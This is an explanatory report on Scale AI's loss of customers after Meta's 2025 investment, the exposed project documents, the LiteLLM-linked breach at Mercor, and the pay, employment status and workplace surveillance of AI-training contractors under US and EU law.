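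Scale tried to reassure its other customers. Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised on 18 June, in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. They wrote that Scale kept each customer's data separate and that Wang would take no part in daily operations. The board's rules also provided for directors with a conflict of interest to step aside. Droege said in Bloomberg Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta, a customer since 2019, would get no preferential access.

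These promises covered files and meetings but gave less protection for what people already knew. Wang had run Scale for nine years and presumably knew a lot about what Google and OpenAI were buying. He still had a duty to keep that information confidential, but those customers could not check whether it influenced his decisions at Meta.

### The customers that withdrew

Within a week of the announcement, reports had four large customers leaving or reducing their work with Scale. Only OpenAI confirmed it.

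| Customer | Position in June 2025 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Planned to cut ties and was already talking to Scale's competitors | Five unnamed sources; Google declined to comment |
| Microsoft | Backing away | Unnamed sources; Microsoft declined to comment |
| xAI | Looking to leave | One unnamed source; xAI did not respond |
| OpenAI | Phasing out its work with Scale, a process it had begun before the deal | An OpenAI spokesperson |

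According to Reuters' sources, Google was Scale's largest customer and had paid it about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue of $870 million. Google had planned to pay about $200 million in 2025. Two of the sources said the structure of labelling contracts would let Google leave quickly.

Just after the deal, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep working with Scale because "we don't want to ice the ecosystem". Days later, however, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that OpenAI was phasing the work out. The two statements may be compatible, since OpenAI could keep using Scale while winding the work down. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, reports that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

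It is unclear whether these customers left entirely. In *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, Faisal (2026) writes that several customers "paused" their business, and still lists OpenAI and Google among the developers Scale's specialist team serves. Some of the work may have continued or resumed, or the list may be out of date.

### Distrust of Meta or a change in demand

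Scale's competitors, which stood to gain from its losses, said these customers had left out of distrust. Jonathan Siddharth, the chief executive of Turing, told Reuters that AI developers now regarded a vendor's neutrality as essential. Handshake's chief executive said demand had tripled overnight, and Labelbox's chief executive expected the company to gain hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by the end of the year.

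OpenAI gave a different explanation. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that over the previous six to 12 months the company had concluded that Scale lacked the expertise it needed. OpenAI wanted more specialised data to build models that reason through problems and agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. A person familiar with the matter said OpenAI had increasingly turned to newer vendors such as Mercor.

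Scale did have specialists, including contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees, but this did not guarantee good data. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc, about a Scale project called "Bulba Experts" that trained Google's AI and was supposed to use experts in relevant fields. But between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and text written by chatbots, and in many cases still got paid.

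Meta's behaviour also suggests a problem with the quality of Scale's data. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a post on casilli.fr that is highly critical of Scale, cites a TechCrunch report that Meta found the data below standard and turned to Mercor and Surge AI. Meta is unlikely to have been worried about its own stake in Scale, so if the report is right, a customer could have good reasons to use other suppliers even without a conflict of interest.

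Neither explanation fits every customer. OpenAI began to leave months before the deal, so distrust of Meta can't have been its original reason, though it may have made OpenAI leave sooner. Google had been spreading its orders among more vendors for over a year, according to three of Reuters' sources, but it also planned to spend a third more with Scale in 2025, which it would not have done if it had given up on Scale's data. It then began moving all its key contracts in the week of the deal, which points strongly to Meta as the cause. Already having other vendors would have made the move easier.

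There is too little evidence to explain what Microsoft and xAI did. Surge's revenue passed Scale's in 2024, so Scale was losing its lead before Meta bought the stake.

### Documents that anyone could open

Later in June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters reviewed 85 documents with thousands of pages in all. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, summarises what they contained:

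- at least seven confidential manuals for Google, which described problems with its chatbot Bard, such as trouble answering complex questions, and told contractors how to address them
- labelled audio clips for training Meta's chatbots to speak, with standards for how expressive they should be
- details of at least ten xAI projects, including "Project Xylophone", a set of 700 prompts for improving conversation on a wide range of subjects

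Some files were marked confidential, and strangers could edit some of them. Scale had tried to disguise its customers' identities, but a few documents still carried Google's branding. Google had renamed Bard to Gemini in 2024, so some of this material was probably of little use to a competitor. But it was the sort of information that customers feared Meta might obtain through its stake, and Meta could have viewed it with only a link.

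The exposed documents also included spreadsheets listing thousands of contractors' personal email addresses, with labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was called "Good and Bad Folks" and another "move all cheating taskers". Others recorded pay disputes and the names of people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned", which shows that some accusations against labellers were wrong. Anyone who found the files could have read accusations that the people named may never have seen.

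Scale said it was investigating and had stopped all users from publicly sharing documents on its systems. The contractors who called the arrangement "incredibly janky" had a point, but it was also convenient because a vendor that adds large numbers of freelancers to a project in a few days can give them all the instructions with one link. Giving each person access separately takes longer, and someone has to remove that access when the person leaves.

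Ticong's summary doesn't mention any sign that a competitor had used the documents. Business Insider published its findings after the reports about Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the exposure can't explain why those companies withdrew unless they already knew about it.

### The attack on Mercor

Mercor, one of the vendors that gained from Scale's trouble, had its own security failure in March 2026. It began when a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their applications to AI services. When companies installed the altered version, the code collected credentials from their machines, such as passwords and access keys. An attacker can use these to log in to a company's systems as a member of staff would.

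This is called a supply-chain attack because the hackers break into a supplier's product to reach its customers. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. The malicious code was online for only a few hours, but Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that it may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

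Mercor confirmed that it was one of the companies affected. It said it had acted promptly to contain the breach and that outside investigators were at work, but it didn't answer Fortune's questions about what the attackers had taken. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples Lapsus$ published appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It was unclear how the group had obtained the material.

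Fortune estimates that one terabyte holds about 1,000 hours of video. Mercor interviews applicants on camera, so recordings could make up much of the four terabytes. Customers were more worried by unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed their datasets and details of secret projects. The recordings may matter more to the contractors, because they can't change their face or voice the way they can change a password.

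Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and a class action over contractors' data affected more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) called Meta's decision a pause, but by July Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) said the breach had "cost it Meta".

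Unlike Scale, Mercor was not partly owned by a competitor of its customers, but this did not protect it from a bad software update. A developer can reduce the damage from such incidents by dividing its work among vendors so that none of them sees all of it, although this gives attackers more companies to break into. It can also bring the work in-house. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Reuters in 2025 that many AI developers wanted to hire their own labellers to keep their data secure. Meta's use of its own engineers in 2026 is consistent with this, though security may not have been its main reason.

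### Mercor and Surge AI

Investors doubled Mercor's valuation despite the breach. Mercor had raised $350 million at a valuation of $10 billion in October 2025. On 10 November 2026, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. The investors included the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Salesforce. The valuation reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show whether customers had forgiven the breach.

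Mercor's largest known cost is contractor pay, which would total about $1.5 billion a year at the July 2026 rate. Foody also wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, which don't include contractor pay.

Foody said Mercor's network had more than five million experts getting paid to train AI. About 30,000 people work on its platform in a given week, or 0.6% of that number, so most of the five million are better understood as people Mercor could call on.

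Mercor now wants to sell to ordinary companies as well as AI developers. It proposes to test how well AI agents do a company's actual work, then use the results to train a freely available model for that company. Its 2026 purchase of Deeptune supports this plan, because Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications where agents can practise.

Foody argued that serving both groups is an advantage because "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". He didn't say that Mercor passes on customers' data, and a vendor can legitimately get better at writing rubrics through practice. But a company that lets Mercor study how it works might reasonably ask which lessons Mercor will keep private.

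Surge AI, the other large rival, had less than a tenth as many employees as Scale in 2025, though its revenue had been higher the year before. Contractors do most of Surge's labelling, so the comparison shows how few permanent staff a vendor needs and doesn't measure labellers' productivity.

### Scale's turn to companies and governments

The layoffs of July 2025 would have eliminated roughly 200 jobs if Scale still had 1,500 employees. In a memo quoted by GovTech, Droege wrote that the generative AI division had ended up with too many layers and confusion about its purpose. That explanation is plausible, but Scale had also just lost orders from its largest customer, which would have left the division with less work.

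By September, Scale was moving beyond labelling into AI applications and services, with a focus on government, Droege said in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). These applications are systems built around existing AI models to do a particular organisation's work. Customers such as hospitals and government departments have less reason to worry about Meta, because they don't compete with it to build chatbots. Reuters' sources had predicted that Scale's government and self-driving customers would stay.

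In July 2026 Scale appointed a permanent chief executive, Francis deSouza, who had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud and had earlier run the genetics company Illumina. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, saw the choice of someone with experience in selling to businesses as a sign of Scale's new direction. Scale expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months. DeSouza told Axios that he expected the need for labelling to keep growing too (*Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO*, 2026).

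Scale has since signed agreements with the hospital group Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher. In Mohamed's *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, published by Scale in November 2026, the company advises governments not to start by asking which model to use, because they can replace a model every few months. It argues that the harder decision is how much of the surrounding system to build themselves and how much to buy. The advice is sensible, but it also suits Scale, which sells the surrounding system.

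On 3 December 2026 Business Insider reported that Scale was cutting jobs on the team that serves frontier labs, the developers of the most advanced models. A person familiar with the decision told the publication that dozens of people had lost their jobs. Scale confirmed the cuts without giving a number, and said it was still investing in this business but restructuring the team to suit customers' changing needs.

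The cuts alone don't show that Scale is giving up on AI developers. In mid-2026 it had about 1,300 full-time employees, only 13% fewer than before the Meta deal, and was aiming for revenue of more than $1 billion that year. But $1 billion would be only about 15% more than its revenue in 2024, which had roughly tripled in two years.

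## Employment status and monitoring of AI trainers in the United States and Europe, 2024 to 2026

Scale's 1,300 full-time employees don't include the people on Outlier, whom the company treats as independent contractors. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, a statement by the European privacy group noyb, puts their number at more than 900,000, though that may include people who signed up and rarely work. The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* cites an estimate by Glenn Danas, a lawyer for such workers, that platforms like Outlier have hundreds of thousands of workers in total.

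A contractor runs a business and sells its services, like a plumber who quotes a price and brings the tools. An employee works under someone else's direction and gets legal protection in return. Misclassification means treating someone as a contractor who is legally an employee. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Stipulated Partial Judgment* (2026), in a case against the shift-work app WorkWhile, lists what misclassified workers allegedly lost, including pay for all hours worked, overtime, meal and rest breaks, sick leave and repayment of business expenses.

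For AI trainers, being paid for all hours worked may matter most, because platforms often don't pay them for time spent being trained. If they were employees, the vendor would have to pay for that time.

### California's ABC test

California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things, known as A, B and C. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, sets out the test. The table shows how each side might argue the case of a hypothetical student in Los Angeles who rates chatbot answers on Outlier for 25 hours a week.

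| What Scale would have to prove | Argument for a contractor | Argument for an employee |
|---|---|---|
| A. The student is free from its control | The student chooses when to work and can stop at any time | Outlier sets the instructions, the time limit and the pay |
| B. The work is outside its usual business | Scale runs software that connects labellers with AI developers | Scale sells the labels that the student produces |
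| C. The student has an independent business doing this kind of work | The student may also work for other platforms | The student has no clients or business of their own |

Scale's best argument is probably flexibility. It has said that contributors choose when and how much they work, according to *Data work is too secretive* in Tech Policy Press. Few employees can take a day off without asking. But people can choose their hours and still have little say in how they do the work, and Scale would also have to satisfy parts B and C of the ABC test.

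Part B looks the hardest to prove, since customers pay Scale for labelled data. Part C depends more on the person. A translator with a dozen clients might count as an independent business, while the student almost certainly wouldn't. California exempts some freelance writers and translators from the test if they meet certain conditions, including being able to set or negotiate their own rates.

US federal law is less strict than California law. Courts consider several factors to decide whether a worker depends on the company economically or is self-employed, and no single factor is decisive. The student could therefore be an employee under California law and a contractor under federal law.

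### The lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale on 10 December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney said Scale had advertised $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or refused pay when a task ran past its time limit. The complaint also alleged that software periodically took screenshots of workers' computers and that Scale moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) also reports the claim that workers had too little time to draft answers to questions about self-harm and violence.

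In January 2025 a second former worker, Rogowicz, said that a typical day lasted about ten hours and that Outlier paid for five of them. Some of the unpaid time went on training and reading instructions. Rogowicz calculated that the pay came to $15 an hour, $1 below California's minimum wage at the time. The shortfall could be much larger, because employers in California can't use high pay for some hours to make up for paying nothing for others. An employee would be owed $80 a day for five unpaid hours at $16, before any overtime.

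A third group of workers sued that January over psychological harm. They said they had to "immerse themselves in deeply unsettling, often traumatic scenarios" without mental health support, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. Sama's salaried labellers in Kenya described similar harm, so employee status would not necessarily have protected the workers who sued.

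Chloe Agape, who sued in May 2025, started at Scale as a contractor in November 2023. Scale made her an hourly employee in March 2024 and a salaried one that June. Agape said that the work was similar throughout, and that even as a full-time employee she got no meal or rest breaks and felt pressure not to record overtime. If she is right, becoming an employee gave her legal rights that she couldn't use in practice.

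On the day Agape sued, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into possible breaches of federal wage law by Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and Upwork. The investigation had been under way since at least August 2024. Gazetteer SF linked the decision to the Trump administration's looser enforcement on contract work. The decision doesn't establish that the companies obeyed the law.

Clarkson, the law firm that brought the first suit against Scale, also sued Surge AI in 2025. Dzieza reports in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* that the workers accuse Surge of tightly controlling how and when they work, and of not paying for the extensive training and testing they must complete before a project. Clarkson represents workers in suits against several similar platforms. The class action that followed Mercor's 2026 data breach concerns contractors' personal information,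 not their employment status.

| Case | Main allegation | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| McKinney against Scale, December 2024 | Misclassification and unpaid wages | $12.5 million settlement with a court's preliminary approval |
| Rogowicz against Scale, January 2025 | Misclassification and unpaid wages | Awaiting trial in May 2025 |
| Outlier workers against Scale, January 2025 | Psychological harm | Unresolved in May 2025 |
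| Agape against Scale, May 2025 | Unpaid hours, missed breaks and overtime | Filed on 9 May 2025 |
| Workers against Surge AI, 2025 | Misclassification and unpaid training | Filed in 2025 |
| US Department of Labor inquiry | Possible breaches of federal wage law | Dropped on 9 May 2025 |

None of these outcomes established that AI trainers are employees. Scale denied liability when it settled with McKinney, and told Gazetteer SF in 2025 that feedback from contributors was "overwhelmingly positive". The settlement is open to people who worked for Scale as contributors, directly or through HireArt or Smart Ecosystem, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. Preliminary approval lets the parties notify these people, who can object before the court makes a final decision.

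King & Siegel, a firm looking for clients with similar claims, sees the payment as a sign that Scale would have struggled with A and B. That is a reasonable guess, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. The payment equals about five days of Scale's 2024 revenue and is meant to settle more than five years of claims. Scale can probably afford it more easily than paying every contributor for waiting and training from now on.

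### The Ghost Workers survey

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives a broader picture of US data work than lawsuits, which describe a few people's experience. It combines a survey of 160 workers with 15 in-depth interviews. The union's Alphabet Workers Union carried out the study with TechEquity, which campaigns on the effects of the technology industry. Both groups want better conditions for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part. The groups had no public list of data workers from which to draw a random sample.

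Survey respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. For someone on the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours a week would reduce effective hourly pay from $15 to $11.76, which is above the federal minimum of $7.25 but below the minimum in many states.

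Some of the findings matter to buyers as well as workers, because they describe conditions that may affect the quality of the labels. Among people who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. These are workers' own judgements, and the survey didn't check their labels.

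The report also acknowledges that workers value flexible and accessible work, which fits Scale's account of why people use its platform. Paying for waiting time could reduce some of that flexibility, because a company that pays people to wait has a reason to limit how many can log in and when. The survey can't show how many workers would accept such limits for steadier pay.

The Communications Workers of America concluded that US data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. The unpaid waiting and sudden loss of work are similar, but $15 an hour is more than 16 times Scale's figure for average hourly pay in Venezuela.

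### noyb's complaints about Outlier

In Europe, Outlier workers have used privacy law, which protects contractors and employees alike. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a non-profit based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale, each on behalf of one worker, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Two of the complaints went to the Austrian regulator, and one each went to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. A company with a main office in the EU would normally deal with one lead regulator. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Scale has no main office in the EU, so each worker complained to the regulator in their own country. The four regulators could reach different conclusions about the same platform.

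Much of the evidence comes from *Surveillance at scale*, a report that the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works published on 15 October. Its researchers interviewed 35 European workers and examined the software that Outlier ran. Both groups also helped noyb with the complaints, so the report and the complaints are not independent sources.

IrpiMedia's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), an Italian article about the report, puts the interviewees' average earnings at about €1,200 a month, 30% less than they needed to live on. Most interviewees had degrees. Outlier released tasks in batches that several people could see at once, and whoever clicked first got the work. The usual time limit was about 20 minutes, and workers said that going over it halved their pay. One former worker, called Clara in the article, said she rushed from one task to the next so that others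 wouldn't take them.

The complaints first concern trackers, small pieces of code that make a worker's browser send information to another company. According to noyb, services including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook received details such as internet addresses, identifiers and the page a worker was on. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a recording of one Dutch worker's internet traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to seven services. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that one of these, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing and sent data every few seconds.

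IrpiMedia reports that the research found 16 trackers, while Reuters found references to as many as 19 in the complaints. The number could depend on which pages a worker opened and what counts as a tracker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), DiPLab found that the recorded activity could be turned into a video of a whole work session, though this doesn't show that anyone at Scale watched such a video.

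noyb also objects to identity checks by a company called Persona, for which workers submit identity documents and a video of their face. It says that Outlier repeated these checks without explaining why. In its privacy policy, Scale allows for keeping verification data for up to two years after a person's last contact with the platform, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*.

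Finally, noyb says that four workers asked for a copy of their personal data and got no answer. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond. This claim may be the easiest for regulators to settle, since they can ask Scale for any replies it sent.

Scale rejected the complaints on 28 October as "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it disclosed its practices, contributors agreed to them, and it used the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect customers' projects and pay people correctly. It also said it did not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by early November. noyb has asked for fines, which under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Scale was aiming for $1 billion in revenue in 2026, and 4% of that would be about $40 million.

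### Fraud checks and proportionality

Scale has a problem with fraud. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, including an advertisement with a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. A face check at sign-up can't catch someone who buys the account later, which is a good reason to repeat the check. Screen images can also help catch labellers who use chatbots.

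Under the GDPR, a company with a good reason to monitor workers may still collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. It should use a less intrusive check if one would work as well, and it may also have to weigh its own needs against the workers' rights.

In a notice dated 19 August 2026, described by Popular AI, Scale says its screen-monitoring tool takes an image about once a minute on monitored projects and sometimes records video. An eight-hour day would produce about 480 images, which can include private messages on the screen or information about other people. But contributors start the tool themselves, and it can't use the webcam or microphone. Scale says it deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it needs them for an investigation, and usually keeps video for 90 days.

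Scale stressed consent in its public reply to noyb, but its legal basis for screen monitoring under the GDPR is "legitimate interests" rather than consent. That basis requires the weighing described above and is probably the safer choice, because consent has to be freely given. Someone who refuses the monitoring can't do paid sessions on the monitored project. They can still work on other projects, but there may be none available that week.

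Face checks need a stronger justification, because the GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people. Legitimate interests alone aren't enough, and companies usually need explicit consent. Regulators may therefore have to decide whether workers can freely consent to a check they must pass to get paid.

Advertising trackers are the hardest part of the monitoring to defend as fraud prevention, because telling TikTok or Facebook that someone has opened a page on Outlier doesn't help establish who is doing the work. According to Popular AI's summary, Scale's privacy policy describes sharing personal information with advertising networks for marketing. If the page details identified a project, sharing them would also undermine the confidentiality that Scale says its monitoring protects.

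Monitoring can also hurt Scale's case on employment status, because a vendor that monitors workers more closely looks more like their employer. Screenshots and time limits help Scale check work and catch cheating, but McKinney cited both as evidence that Scale controlled its workers.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive, covers both employment status and monitoring. It was adopted in October 2024, and member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and applies to companies based outside the EU if people do the work inside it. It applies only to platforms that use automated monitoring or decision-making to organise paid work, which appears to include Outlier. Workers hired through an intermediary, such as a staffing firm, are also protected.

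Countries must presume that someone is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise. This is less favourable to workers than California's test, which presumes employment without first requiring any facts about control. National law and collective agreements also help determine what counts as control, so an Outlier worker could be classed as an employee in one country but not in another.

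The directive's monitoring rules also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. Platforms may not use automated systems to process private conversations, or to collect data while someone is neither working nor offering to work. They may not identify a worker by searching a database of many people's faces. They may still compare a selfie with the same person's identity document, so a check like Persona's isn't automatically illegal under the directive, though it must also comply with the GDPR.

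The directive could make the most difference when a platform accuses a worker of cheating. Scale says in its notice that automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screen image. Under the directive, a person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker is entitled to written reasons and a review. The platform must also give reasons for refusing to pay for finished work. Reviewers on OpenAI projects had instructions not to explain their suspicions of AI use, which would be hard to continue in Europe if those suspicions led to workers losing their accounts or pay.

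For people who already had contracts, the EU Platform Work Directive's presumption of employment applies only from 2 December 2026, so it doesn't help them claim wages for earlier years. If a country has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, workers there generally can't enforce it directly against a private company and must wait for the national law. The directive doesn't cover labellers in Kenya, the Philippines or Venezuela, even when they work on the same project as someone in Paris.
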